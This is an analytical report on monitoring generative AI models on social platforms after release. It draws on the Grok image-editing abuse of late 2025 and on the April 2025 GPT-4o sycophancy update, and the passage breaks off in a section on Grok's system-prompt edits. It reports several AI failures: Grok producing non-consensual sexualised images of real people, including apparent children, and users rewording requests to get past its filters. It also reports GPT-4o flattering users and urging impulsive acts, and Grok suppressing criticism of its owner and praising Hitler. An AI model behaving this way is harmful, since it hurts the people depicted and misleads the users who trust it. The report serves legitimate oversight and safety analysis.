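# Continuous monitoring of generative AI models on social platforms after release

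## Where generative models sit on social platforms and how they are assessed

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or video in response to a request. Most text generators are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of human writing and compose a reply piece by piece by predicting what comes next. At first, people mainly used generative models on dedicated websites such as ChatGPT. Social media companies have since built them into their platforms.

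Continuous monitoring means measuring a generative model while the public uses it, either constantly or at short intervals, so that someone can act on the results. It is more common to assess a model at set times, especially before its release. Either way, the model's place on the platform matters a good deal because it determines who can see the output.

### The places a model occupies

On X (formerly Twitter), a user can tag the chatbot Grok under a post, often to ask whether the post is true, and Grok's reply appears in the thread for every reader. X and Grok belong to SpaceX, which acquired their parent company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its share offering, reports about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users. The trade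 publication Social Media Today concluded that about 21 percent of X users use Grok, which is slightly off because the 550 million include people who use Grok and never open X. The 117 million figure also doesn't separate public replies from private chats, and it excludes people who only read Grok's posts. On a site with about 350 million posts a day, those readers may well outnumber the people who ask.

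In private messages, the model appears as a contact like any other. Meta offers an assistant called Meta AI in its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called WhatsApp the leading place where people use it. He said daily users had risen 60 percent since the company rebuilt the assistant around its new model, Muse Spark, but gave no total. On its October 2025 call, Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI, according to TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, so the assistant's audience could still grow considerably. Outsiders cannot read people's conversations with the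 assistant, and Meta says it cannot read those held in an incognito mode it added in 2026.

Image and video tools let people make or alter pictures inside the app. Meta released Muse Image in the summer of 2026, and Zuckerberg expects it and a companion video model to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators post. Grok also makes and edits images, and in December 2025 and January 2026 X users used it to sexualise photographs of real people.

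Users don't interact directly with the models that help rank their feeds. An LLM now processes every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels (its short videos) and labels it on matters from topic to tone. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that these labels can be used both to choose what each person sees and to enforce the content rules. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite their own research, in which moderation models wrongly suppressed speech about race, gender, religion or disability more often than other speech. Some posts about disability, for instance, triggered a self-harm warning. When a model makes this kind of error, the post reaches fewer people than it should, and there is no reply from the model that anyone could read and complain about.

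### Fixed assessments and continuous monitoring

A *one-off assessment* is a test or risk review done once, usually before the release of a model or feature. Most pre-release tests are one-off assessments, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed ways of scoring the answers, and red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Small user trials also count. In a trial, the company opens a feature to a small share of its users for some days or weeks and compares them with everybody else. Trials involve *live traffic*, the real requests and replies that pass through a released model, but they end when the company decides whether to go ahead, so they don't cover what users learn to do with the feature afterwards.

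A *periodic assessment* is a review repeated at fixed intervals, such as the yearly risk reports that EU and UK law require of large platforms. Audits may or may not be periodic. In the kind that Metaxa and Engler describe, researchers without inside access send a system controlled questions and analyse the answers, usually at a single point in time and sometimes again at set intervals.

*Continuous monitoring*, by contrast, follows a live system all the time or at short intervals, and its results can trigger action. Its familiar form is the live dashboard, a screen of charts that engineers or safety staff watch. The charts show *signals*. A signal is anything measured that may indicate harm, for example the number of user reports per hour, or the share of replies that a *grader* flags. The grader is a model or a rule that labels an output as harmful or not. A signal means little without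 a *baseline*, the normal level against which somebody judges a change: 400 complaints in a day may be a crisis for one feature and an ordinary Tuesday for another. (A new grader can also move the line on the chart while the model stays exactly as it was, so whoever reads the chart needs to know about both.)

Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, describe a process in which the operator collects traces of use, such as the volume and structure of outputs, and aggregates them over time into signals. The operator then compares the signals with the baseline. When they differ, a person investigates why and decides what to do, and the operator records the finding and the response. Skumanich and Kim want the process to work without tracking individual users or enforcing anything automatically. Leaving enforcement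 to people suits slow changes, such as writing becoming more uniform as people use an assistant, but it works badly for fast ones, because an image tool can produce a great deal of abuse before an analyst finishes reviewing the signals.

Under this definition, people outside the company can also do the measuring. They can run a *longitudinal audit*, asking a model the same questions week after week and recording how the answers change. Metaxa and Engler, who run a system for this, argue that research should move towards such audits.

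The practical difference between the three kinds of assessment is their *detection delay*, the time between the start of a harm and when someone responsible recognises it. If a yearly review were the only check, a harm that began the day after one review could continue for nearly twelve months before the next. An hourly signal could shorten the delay to hours if it responds to that harm and somebody is watching it.

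### Model, product, platform, population

An assessment's scope matters as much as its timing. Suppose a user asks a platform's assistant for the last day to register to vote. The underlying model gave the right date in the laboratory, but on the platform the assistant also has a search tool, which fetches an outdated page. The assistant replies in a public thread with last year's date, and the mistake starts an argument. Because arguments hold people's attention, the feed shows the thread to two million users. Some of them may miss the deadline, or none may, if the election office has sent everyone a letter.

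The example contains four things to assess: the model, the product built around it, the platform that spreads its output, and the effects on a population. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) has categories that roughly match three of them: how companies integrate a model into applications, how people use those applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. It has no separate category for the platform. That is reasonable for a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, because the answer goes to the person who asked, but on a social network a second system decides how many other people will see it.

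A product built on a generative model has other components that affect its answers. It includes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user writes to it. It usually also includes filters that block or rewrite some requests and replies, and often search tools and a memory of earlier conversations. Metaxa and Engler point out that two services may advertise the same model and still behave differently because their filters differ. Because of memory, two users of the same service can also get different answers to the same question. The operator can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon without changing the model. Companies disclose such edits inconsistently, so outside testers may not know that a product has changed since they tested it.

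On a social platform, harm can lie in a pattern across many messages. Skumanich and Kim list several patterns that tests of single replies would not reveal: a sudden jump in the volume of output, the same template of persuasion in unrelated conversations, an invented persona maintained for weeks, and a technique that moves from one service to another. Each message might pass inspection even if it is one of a thousand near-copies posted from a thousand accounts as part of a campaign. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data, so it doesn't show how common these patterns are, but the argument that single-reply tests would miss them doesn't depend on data.

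Effects on a population are even further removed from a model's outputs, and even a complete record of accurate outputs would not show what they are. Metaxa and Engler describe an experiment in which people who researched political issues with an LLM gained as much knowledge as people who used Google Search. They also cite research suggesting that learning from LLM summaries may be shallower than learning from a web search, and an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit, which concluded that the release of ChatGPT increased ideological division there but reduced toxicity and hostility between the camps.

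A model that does badly in the laboratory may still do little damage if the product's filters work or hardly anyone uses the feature. Both alarming and reassuring test results are reasons to look at the other three levels.

### The claim and its opponents

Advocates of continuous monitoring hold that fixed assessments miss harms that arise between them or outside their scope. Stein and colleagues argue that information from before a release cannot fully predict what happens afterwards, because risk comes from real use and from complicated interactions between systems and people. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, similarly argue that good results on benchmarks and model evaluations do not directly correspond to safety in a complex society. Metaxa and Engler add that because models' answers change and often vanish,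 nobody can find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time.

One reason to monitor a model after release is that even a perfect score on a test of 10,000 requests cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* reaches about 3 in 10,000. If each of Grok's 117 million monthly users made a single request, that rate would mean about 35,000 failures a month.

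The opposing claim, that better tests before release would catch most of these harms, has good arguments behind it. A test of a million requests lowers the same upper bound on the failure rate to 3 in a million, or about 350 failures a month, and a company can have other models write the requests. Skumanich and Kim grant that training, red-teaming and filters reduce some classes of harmful output. Many failures also look predictable in hindsight, and a team that had thought of them could have tested for them. Testing has a moral advantage too, because it can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, while monitoring live traffic often detects a harm only because it has already reached someone. Tests also don't require real people's private messages. Stein and colleagues, who want more monitoring, count privacy and cost among its main difficulties.

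The two sides disagree mainly over whether testers can know in advance what people will ask. The bound of 3 in a million holds only if the million test requests resemble the ones that arrive after release. On a social platform, some of those requests arise only because the tool has been released, as users see what others have got it to do and copy their methods. The bound also applies only to the product as tested, so strictly speaking, testers have to restart the count from zero after the system prompt changes.

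Little public data exists on how much of the harm could have been caught by testing before release and how much only by monitoring afterward. Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies which control access to their models do monitor for violations of their rules, but found little evidence that they share even summaries of what they see. Individual incidents are therefore the best evidence available. An incident supports the case for better testing if a test that was practical the day before the release or update would have exposed the failure, given what people knew then. It supports the case for monitoring if the failure depended on something that users or engineers did later.

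Some incidents will count for neither, because a test or live use warned the company and it carried on anyway. Stein and colleagues draw on medicine, where incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow. If nobody has the authority to act on a monitoring dashboard, it will record the harm without shortening it.

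## Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok could edit photographs of real people months before December 2025. xAI let the public @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which is better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. These dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under the country's privacy law. Journalists reported as early as May 2025 that users were asking Grok to undress women in photos. In December the editing feature became easier to access, and far more people saw others using it.

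### Day by day

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's own website to edit the picture, and they could then download the result or post it on X. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December, perhaps because few people had noticed it over Christmas. Users could also still use an older method, which was to reply to somebody's photo, tag @Grok and say what to change. The new picture would then appear in the thread. The Commissioner found that the complaints mostly concerned this older method, so the button may have mattered partly because it drew attention to something Grok already did.

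The trend seems to have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves for marketing. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented, according to *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a post by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made images.

X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December, from concerns that people had raised in public. X started its crisis protocol, and the two companies began "sweeps", searches for posts that broke the rules. The @Grok account apologised the same day for a sexualised image of two young girls. (The account is automated, so its apology is poor evidence of what the staff knew.)

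On 31 December, Musk shared a joke picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the previous nine days. Copyleaks made the first outside count, also on 31 December. Its staff browsed the photo tab of Grok's account and saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. That figure was probably far too low, since @Grok had been posting about 24 images a minute in the days before, and around half the images in a sample from that week showed someone in minimal clothing. Still, Copyleaks needed less than a day of browsing to see that something was wrong.

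French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The next day Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 5 January the European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large count. A day later, Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) reported that X appeared to be limiting some requests, but that users were getting the same results by rewording them. On 7 January, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

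X then limited @Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). xAI told the Commissioner that on 8 January it also stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. If so, the block worked badly at first, because paying users could still get such edits on 9 January, according to a timeline by the news site Futurism.

By 12 January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the UK regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. That day X announced that nobody could use @Grok any longer to show real people in revealing clothing. xAI told the Commissioner that it had put the same protections on Grok's website and app on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that people could still make sexual content there in private.

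People on X noticed first, and their public complaints alerted the company. The detection delay was four or five days from the release of the button, or more than seven months from the first press reports of such requests, although nobody has shown how common the practice was for most of that time. The company then took eleven days, from 28 December, to introduce the first technical restrictions. About 93 percent of the images that @Grok posted between 22 December and 8 January date from 31 December or later, when the company already knew, so an earlier alarm would have prevented little unless the company had also acted on it faster.

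### Three estimates of the scale

AI Forensics collected its data on 2 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes about 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and about 20,000 images that @Grok had made, all from 25 December to 1 January and not filtered by subject. A language model classed at least a quarter of the mentions as requests for images. Google's Gemini model labelled each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. It found minimal attire in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of the people dressed this way appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions, though a check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

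The New York Times got its total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Conger and colleagues ran two graders on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One identified images containing women and the other identified sexual images, and people reviewed a selection of the results. The reporters estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women, an estimate they called conservative. Applied to the 4.4 million total, 41 percent is about 1.8 million images.

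The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it believes Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With AI assistance, it counted 12,995 sexualised images (65 percent), of which 101 probably showed children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, this gives an estimate of about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

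The totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million agree well, since CCDH's period is two days longer. The shares differ mainly because the organisations counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it counted a picture as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach photo could meet that definition. According to The Independent, CCDH's figure for women alone is almost two million, close to the other estimate of 1.8 million. Most of the gap of more than a million therefore comes from CCDH's inclusion of men and children, and only a little from differences in grading.

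Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. TechSpot reports that Oh judged 85 percent of Grok's images to be sexualised, and together with 6,700 an hour this implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The newspaper's total works out at more than 20,000 an hour over the nine days. Either Oh chose a quiet day or the collection missed over half of the images. (Some later reports gave the 6,700 as the figure for the whole day, which is too low by a factor of 24.)

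None of these counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photos, so it couldn't tell which images were edits, which originals were already sexualised, or whether the person shown had agreed. The three million figure includes both the adult performers who started the trend and the women who objected to it.

### Scaling up from 101 images

The figure of 23,000 children, which has appeared in newspapers and lawsuits, is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, or 0.505 percent. CCDH's unrounded total must have been about 4.62 million images, and 0.505 percent of that is about 23,300. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X.

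A different random sample would probably have contained slightly more or fewer than 101 such images. For something this rare, the count typically varies by roughly its square root, which here is about 10. Nineteen out of twenty samples should fall within twice that amount, giving a range of about 81 to 121. Multiplied by 231, this is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The same method puts the number of all sexualised images between 2.97 and 3.03 million, a proportionally much narrower range because it is based on a larger count of 12,995.

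Neither range allows for mistakes by the grader. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95 percent for its grader of sexualised images, a measure that combines false alarms with missed cases. Grading errors of even a few percent on three million images matter more than sampling error, and they affect rare categories even more. A grader that wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as a sexualised child would add 20 false cases to a sample of 20,000, about a fifth of the 101 identified. People can remove false cases by checking each flagged image, but finding the cases the grader missed is much harder because it means looking through the other 19,899 images.

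Estimates of apparent age also depend on judgement. Gemini classified about 2 percent of the people in AI Forensics' sample as 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is less than a third of CCDH's count from a sample of about the same size, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. CCDH's broader definition of a sexualised image and the samples' different dates may explain some of the difference.

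### A narrower count, after the restrictions

The earlier counts could not measure the *prevalence* of non-consensual intimate images, meaning the share of outputs that show them. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) tried to measure it in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to load Grok's public replies at random times of day and collected two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041.

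A conversation counted only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Qwen3.5, an open model, flagged 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers read them all and confirmed 1,526, so more than two in five flags were wrong. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. The prevalence is 3.05 percent with these cases and 2.94 percent without them. Sampling error alone gives a wider range, from about 2.8 to 3.2 percent, and even the researchers sometimes disagreed over whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

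| Measurement | Dates | Images or conversations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | sexualised women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | anyone sexualised, swimwear included | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | sexualised real person, explicitly requested | about 3% |

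The last row of the table has a much narrower definition, so the drop from 65 percent to 3 does not measure how much the restrictions cut the abuse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same category before and after. The share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Limiting the tool to paying users would have reduced the number of images anyway, since verified users had accounted for only 22 percent of them. But it would not obviously have changed what the images showed, so the filters probably contributed to the fall in the share.

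X Corp. told the Canadian Commissioner in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The company's own figure is less useful because it did not say how many violations there had been.

The abuse also continued. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the five weeks they studied, usually in a few percent of each day's image conversations and once in just over 6 percent. By then a few people were responsible for much of it, with nine of the 839 users involved accounting for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. The January surge was probably broader, as 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample.

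### What X contributed

A standalone image tool with the same weak filters could have made the same pictures. Fontana and colleagues say Grok differed because it combined the steps involved in this kind of abuse. Previously, a person had to find a suitable program, upload photos of the target, make the image in private, and distribute it somewhere else. On X, the photo was already in the thread and Grok published the result as a reply, so a user could do all of this with one short post. Pictures made on Grok's own website, by contrast, stay private unless the user shares a link.

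The replies appeared where the person in the photo was likely to see them. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. In several cases a teenager had posted a selfie with a harmless request, and other users then made sexual requests in the same thread. The audience for the altered picture therefore included the person's own followers and friends.

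Public replies also made the practice easy to imitate. Anyone who read the thread saw the picture and the exact prompt that produced it, and could reuse that prompt under another photo. The number of requests on one day therefore depended partly on how many people had seen the results the day before. Private tools spread more slowly because users have to tell one another about them. Some abusers preferred that, and Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* quotes one who complained that so much public use would ruin things and that people should stick to private groups.

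Musk also promoted the feature in a post on 31 December. The number of images rose fourteenfold between the nine days before the post and the nine days that began with it. The post probably had a large effect, given how many people follow Musk, but these counts can't separate its effect from those of the new button, the holidays and the press coverage, which all fell within the same fortnight. Musk kept promoting Grok after the complaints arrived. Indicator counted at least 30 posts by him on 7 and 8 January that celebrated Grok's users and features.

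X also hosted the images, and it removed them slowly and incompletely. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January people could still open 29 percent, or about 29, of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image file's direct address could still open the image, so a monitoring system that counts deleted posts would have recorded those cases as solved.

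### What X could have measured within hours

The outside researchers worked only with public posts, and sometimes against the company's wishes. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into AI-made sexual images on the platform. X had every request, image and report, and could have tracked several signals with existing methods.

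The simplest signal to monitor is volume. @Grok's baseline before New Year was about 1,400 images an hour, and the average over the next nine days was above 20,000. An alarm set at three times the baseline would have gone off early in the surge. But volume can rise because of a successful launch as well as a scandal, and X seems to have treated the increase mostly as good news. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

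X would have needed a second signal, the share of images that a grader flags. It could have estimated this from a random sample instead of checking every picture. In a sample of 400 images an hour, a true share of one half would show up as 45 to 55 percent, which is accurate enough to act on. The grader could be a cheap general-purpose model of the kind that Bouchaud used, with a person checking a few dozen of the flagged images. If about half of the latest pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear, a moderator could notice the problem without a statistical test.

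An alarm that responds only to change might not have gone off, though. No public figure exists for the share in November. If it was already high, a grader that compared each hour with the last would have flagged nothing. For this kind of harm, X would also have needed a fixed limit above which someone had to investigate, whatever the trend.

In Bouchaud's chart of the most common words in the image requests, "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" stood out. X could also have compared two account numbers to check whether the person making a request owned the photo, which is a rough indication of consent. Flagging only requests that used undressing words under somebody else's picture would have left out most of the performers who were editing their own. Repeated requests of this kind from one account, or from many accounts under one photo, would have been further warnings.

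Complaints were the signal that eventually worked, but they are slow because somebody has to be harmed, notice it and object. They also depend on people believing that reporting is worth the trouble, and X users had reason to doubt that. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly. Few reports could therefore mean that users had given up on reporting.

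When the Commissioner asked for the number of harmful deepfakes, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce a figure for Grok's standalone service. X Corp. could say only that it had removed 126 posts after users in Canada reported them. The Commissioner recommended that both companies monitor regularly for sexualised deepfakes, in a way that protects privacy and "not only in response to an incident". The companies disputed the findings but agreed to follow the recommendation.

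### Whether a check before launch would have been enough

Perhaps none of this monitoring would have been necessary if somebody had tested the tool before the button appeared. AI Forensics points out that users got these pictures with plain requests and did not need to trick Grok. Even if Grok had complied only half the time, a tester who spent a few minutes making five such requests would have had a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one succeed.

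The company, however, said in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) that people who made such images had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. The companies had also told the Commissioner that users hid their intentions behind innocent words such as "paint" or "floss". Some users surely did. Copyleaks saw rewording on 6 January, but X had already begun to block the obvious requests by then, and the common words in Bouchaud's December sample were not disguised.

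The danger was also foreseeable. xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content in August 2025, and consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, asked for an investigation that month. In January, the federation's director of AI and privacy, Winters (2026), reminded regulators of the request and called the images the result of foreseeable choices. xAI had written in its own privacy assessment that a model could produce realistic images for sexual exploitation, but it rated the risk as low, given its safeguards, and did not consider that many people might do this at once.

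xAI had not assessed the @Grok account separately, either. It argued that the account processed no new data and merely gave people another way to reach existing features. That is true of the model and wrong about the product, because the other way in was public. X Corp.'s assessment covered an older image model, and the company added Grok Imagine to it only in March 2026. (X's yearly risk report for the EU discussed generative AI without naming Grok.) The Commissioner concluded that with forethought the companies could have built a less harmful tool at a comparable cost.

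On this evidence, a simple check would probably have prevented most of the harm, provided that a failed check could stop the launch. The episode therefore supports competent testing more than continuous monitoring, at least for the first wave. The check would also have had to come at the right time. Photo editing arrived in the spring of 2025 and improved in July, but the surge came in December, after a change that a busy team could easily have seen as only a new button.

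The later cases were harder. In three quarters of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user's requests combined two or more kinds of change, such as a different pose and a more transparent fabric. Some users supplied a second photo and asked Grok to copy the outfit. Each change can look innocent by itself, and a test list written in December would have contained few of these combinations. Users developed some of them in response to the filters, and a company can only learn about those by watching how people use the tool. A prevalence of 3 percent after two rounds of restrictions is therefore a stronger reason for monitoring than the millions of images in January.

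Both approaches assume that the company wanted to stop the images, which some people doubt. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools at a meeting before the surge. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026, claiming that executives deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company says that such images have no place on X or in Grok. If the states are right, a test before launch or an hourly chart would only have shown the executives results they already intended.

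## Updates to live chatbots that went wrong in 2025: GPT-4o and Grok

Users could see the "Edit Image" button, but a company can also change a chatbot without changing anything on the screen, by training its model further, rewriting its system prompt or altering the code that decides what text the model receives. Unless the company tests again, the public then has a product that nobody has assessed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people. In May a change to Grok's instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and television, and after another change in July it praised Hitler. OpenAI has explained its mistake in more detail than xAI has, but ChatGPT is a standalone chatbot, and some of this would have happened differently on a social platform.

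### The checks before the April update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates the model. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

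| Check | What it covered | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | High enough to reach the shortlist |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in conversation | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
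| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI also red-teams its most advanced models, but it doesn't say whether it did so for this update.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet added their tests to the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered people who want to do harm, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks an ordinary question. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that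 drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI and these employees disagree about what the spot checks found. According to OpenAI, some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too keen to validate the user, and that the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had detected the fault before the launch. The company admits that it was wrong to put the good trial results ahead of the testers' doubts.

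### What a thumbs-up measures

In a late stage of training, the model writes answers and the company scores them on several *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

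An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job and open a café. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 30 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training repeats such comparisons many times, so a modest change in the weights can alter the model's manner in every conversation.

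The user trial could not reveal the fault because it relied on much the same signals as the training. Users preferred HH, and more of them came back each day. But a model trained to earn users' approval should do well in such a trial, so the result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. A much larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely and still missed the fault.

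Experiments suggest that other companies would run into the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a less agreeable model, and trusted it more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

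More flattery doesn't always bring more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were more satisfied with the standard assistant (4.41 on average) than with an "objective" one (3.76) or two deliberately sycophantic ones. OpenAI's update may have been more flattering than many people enjoy. An average rating can also hide the people who disliked it. If only one ChatGPT user in ten did, that was still 50 million people.

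Ratings also tend to come too early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings from real conversations with an AI model, including some that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Those conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When users showed signs of having acted on the distortion, the share fell well below average, presumably because some of them regretted it. Users who still believe a wrong answer have no reason to give it a thumbs-down, and the share stayed above average when users had come to believe something false.

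When Grok replies in a public thread, anyone following the thread can like or repost the reply, not just the person who asked. A model trained on those likes and reposts would learn to produce replies that the audience likes, perhaps by siding with the majority or mocking whoever the majority dislikes.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers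 wanted to keep the service stable. The first users had the update for about five days, including more than three days before the first fix. OpenAI has not given exact hours.

The Sunday edit to the system prompt was also a release to hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI mentions no test of it. It was a reasonable emergency measure, but its effect was limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next major model, notes that system prompts are easy to change but influence a model less than further training does.

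The rollback still left a milder form of the fault in place. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, called GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The fault had thus begun at least a month before the HH rollout. HH attracted attention because the change was sudden, but a test that only compared each version with the one before could have missed a series of small changes in the same direction.

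### Grok in May: an edit before dawn

Earlier, in February 2025, X users found that Grok's system prompt had temporarily kept the chatbot from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

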